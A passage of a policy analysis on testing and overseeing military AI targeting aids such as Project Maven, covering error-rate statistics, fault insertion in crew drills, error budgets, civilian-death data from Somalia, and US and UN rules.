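Testers can choose faults from past accidents. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the American research organisation CNA, uses thousands of incidents to describe how civilian harm occurs. In one incident, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Testers should also introduce some faults together, as IFF and data-link problems occurred together on the Gettysburg. A crew that can handle each fault alone may fail when one fault removes the evidence the crew used to detect the other. With five faults, there are ten possible pairs to test.

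### What 300 trials without an error prove

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score in 300 trials therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. In general, after *n* trials without an error, the highest error rate compatible with the result (at 95% confidence) is about 3/*n*.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
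|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A 1% error rate would mean more than 130 wrong targets.

Even 300 good results may be weaker evidence than they seem. If 5% of the contacts were attackers, only 15 trials tested whether the crew would detect one, and a crew that detected all 15 could still have a true miss rate of 18%. Replaying ten scenarios 30 times each also gives much less information than running 300 different scenarios, and summer trials cannot show how the system performs in snow, however many are run.

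Testers can measure rare errors more easily by inserting faults. Suppose a check of records shows that one contact in 1,000 has a stale label, and crews miss 40% of the stale labels that testers insert. Stale labels then cause about four errors in 10,000 decisions. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of trials, whereas 200 inserted stale labels are enough to estimate the crews' miss rate to within about seven percentage points. But this method can't measure faults that nobody thought to insert.

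### Planted errors, drills and software updates

A force can continue this testing during routine work. Airport security software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows the screener whether they caught them. Staff could plant false labels in target files in the same way. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, they have probably found 60% of the real errors too, which suggests a total of 20, eight of them still undiscovered. If the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, more than eight probably remain. Some of the planted errors should therefore be detectable only by checking a separate source, as the mistake at Minab may have been.

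The planted false entries must never reach a weapon. Simulated data in a live warning system caused the false alarm of November 1979, so the software should tag every planted entry and remove it before the list leaves the review stage. Planting false attackers during a live air defence watch would be too dangerous, so crews should face them only in drills.

In other drills, operators should work without the software. Suppose they correctly identify 80% of aircraft without advice when they join a unit and 70% a year later. They have lost some of the independent skill that makes their approval useful, even if their results with the software look as good as before. A test of 200 aircraft each time is just large enough to detect a drop this large. These drills also show how many contacts the crew can handle if an enemy jams the network.

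A test result applies only to the version tested. An update that raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92% may have fixed 5% of cases and introduced errors in another 3%, and operators will keep trusting it in the cases it used to get right. Testers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same cases after every update and list the new mistakes. If there are many new mistakes, or serious ones, the crew needs retesting too. CSET recommends regular certification for units that use decision-support systems, and examinations for operators involved in lethal operations.

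Moving the software to a new region should count as an update. The first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Investigators also need to know which software version was running when something went wrong. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction covers software development, so a force would still need its own log of what each crew's screens showed.

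### Near misses and an error budget

A near miss is an error that somebody caught before it did harm. Near misses are more common than accidents, and the people involved survive to explain what happened. A useful record would include the software version, the label and its source, the operator's first judgment, what exposed the mistake, and how much time was left. CSET suggests that an officer in each unit keep such records and report incidents to a higher authority.

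One possible near miss is known only from press reports. Three US senators asked for an investigation of an aborted military interdiction after Special Operations Command Pacific reportedly distributed intelligence containing false information generated by AI. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish this. If the report is true, the most useful detail would be who noticed the false information and how.

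Public incident databases can't replace internal records. The entry on Minab in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the strike partly to Maven's recommendations. But AI wrote that summary from press coverage, and the OECD warns that the summary doesn't represent its official views.

In an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where a service that fails more than an agreed amount gets no new releases until engineers fix the problem. He points out that civilian deaths don't automatically suspend the AI tools used in American operations.

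An error budget, under which a force suspends a tool after a set number of confirmed errors, protects people only if the force investigates its strikes thoroughly. Suppose the limit is three confirmed errors in 1,000 targets. If investigators find every error, a tool with a true error rate of 0.1% would reach the limit by chance in about 8% of such batches, and a tool with a 1% rate would reach it in nearly all of them. But if investigators find only a tenth of the errors, the tool with the 1% rate would also average about one confirmed error per 1,000 targets, so it would be suspended only about 8% of the time.

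### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Manson's book says Maven's software arrived at an airbase there. The Intercept published the study jointly with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and supplied the data. Airwars compiles its records from military statements, news reports, images, social media posts and released military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

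| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes can therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate for the other 19. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself, because with so few strikes a difference that size would occur by chance about one time in four.

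The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. Earlier strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and made more use of contractors. Shabibi accepts that these factors contributed.

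Other figures suggest that policy was a major cause. A January 2018 article in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive counts at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Biden's, although the Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

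It is also unclear how much American forces in Somalia used Maven. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, special operators there found the early software useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for long, many of the 153 strikes took place without it, and the comparison cannot show whether Maven helped or harmed.

The death counts are disputed too. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing The Guardian, reports that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170. AFRICOM attributes harm to its strikes only if the evidence makes this more likely than not, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. After a strike in April 2018, AFRICOM announced that no civilians had died, but a year later it admitted killing a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported.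 Airwars may also count deaths that other forces caused, or miss deaths in places that reporters can't reach.

Later strikes will be harder to study. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), an article on the news site Antiwar.com.

Palantir responded to the study by saying that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The quoted reply contains no error rates, and the article includes no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it almost impossible to gather enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study found no sign in the public data of the reduction in civilian deaths that Maven's advocates claim, but because of this shortage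 of cases, it doesn't establish that Maven increased them.

The military may also lack the necessary records. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know". If the military logged which tool produced each target alongside the result of each strike, it could compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules.

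### Faster targeting and the missing error counts

The best-known figures for Maven's benefits, such as 20 people reportedly doing the work of 2,000, measure labour and time. A 99% cut in labour per target could come with a lower, unchanged or higher share of wrong targets.

Officials often describe the benefit in terms of volume. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore telling Bloomberg that American forces had "certainly had more opportunities to target". More opportunities help only if the targets are correct. One of the 2024 strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent condolences to his family.

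ARI, an American advocacy group that wants tighter rules for military AI, describes Project Maven in a paper as the clearest available example of an autonomous function that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. ARI gives no source for this claim. The sentences just before it cite a study from June 2016, before Project Maven began in April 2017.

Maven may still have improved accuracy in some tasks, since it has detected people and vehicles that human observers missed. But detecting an object doesn't establish what it is. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi reports that the attack killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor's account is right,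 nobody correctly identified the people in the vehicle that Maven had found.

A fair trial would give the same files to comparable teams with and without Maven, and compare their wrong targets, missed targets and working time. If the teams using Maven worked faster and made no more mistakes than the others, that would be good evidence for adopting it.

### What the rules require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing of hardware and software, including against an enemy who adapts, but it sets no maximum error rate. After a change to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and training that teaches operators and commanders what the system can and can't do.

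In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and officials were revising the directive, according to press accounts of the UN talks in Geneva. The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that it also orders a curriculum on what AI can and can't do. This could help, but training did not change errors of omission in the flight experiments.

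The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns staff against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's summary of *Bloomberg*'s reporting. NDTV reports that the doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide them.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than the directive because it also covers decision-support systems. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously throughout its life and to train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't say how to measure that bias. One way would be to insert faults during a test.

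The UN group of experts on autonomous weapons adopted non-binding guiding principles in 2019 that call for risk assessment and mitigation during design, development, testing and deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the definition of autonomous weapons used in the UN talks covers only single systems that both select and strike a target, so a treaty that used it would not cover target identification systems such as Maven.

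Practice inside the Pentagon is uneven. KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after fielding. Without that monitoring, nobody can tell whether an error rate measured before fielding still holds. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage.

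Congress has begun to ask about these gaps. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

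ARI wants a law that gives a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. A person can read a label in five seconds but can rarely check it against another source. ARI also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate a system's robustness before they win a contract, and to disclose its training data and known ways of failing. This would do more than the delay to expose errors before a strike. The buyer could then add a crew test with inserted faults and repeat it after each major update.
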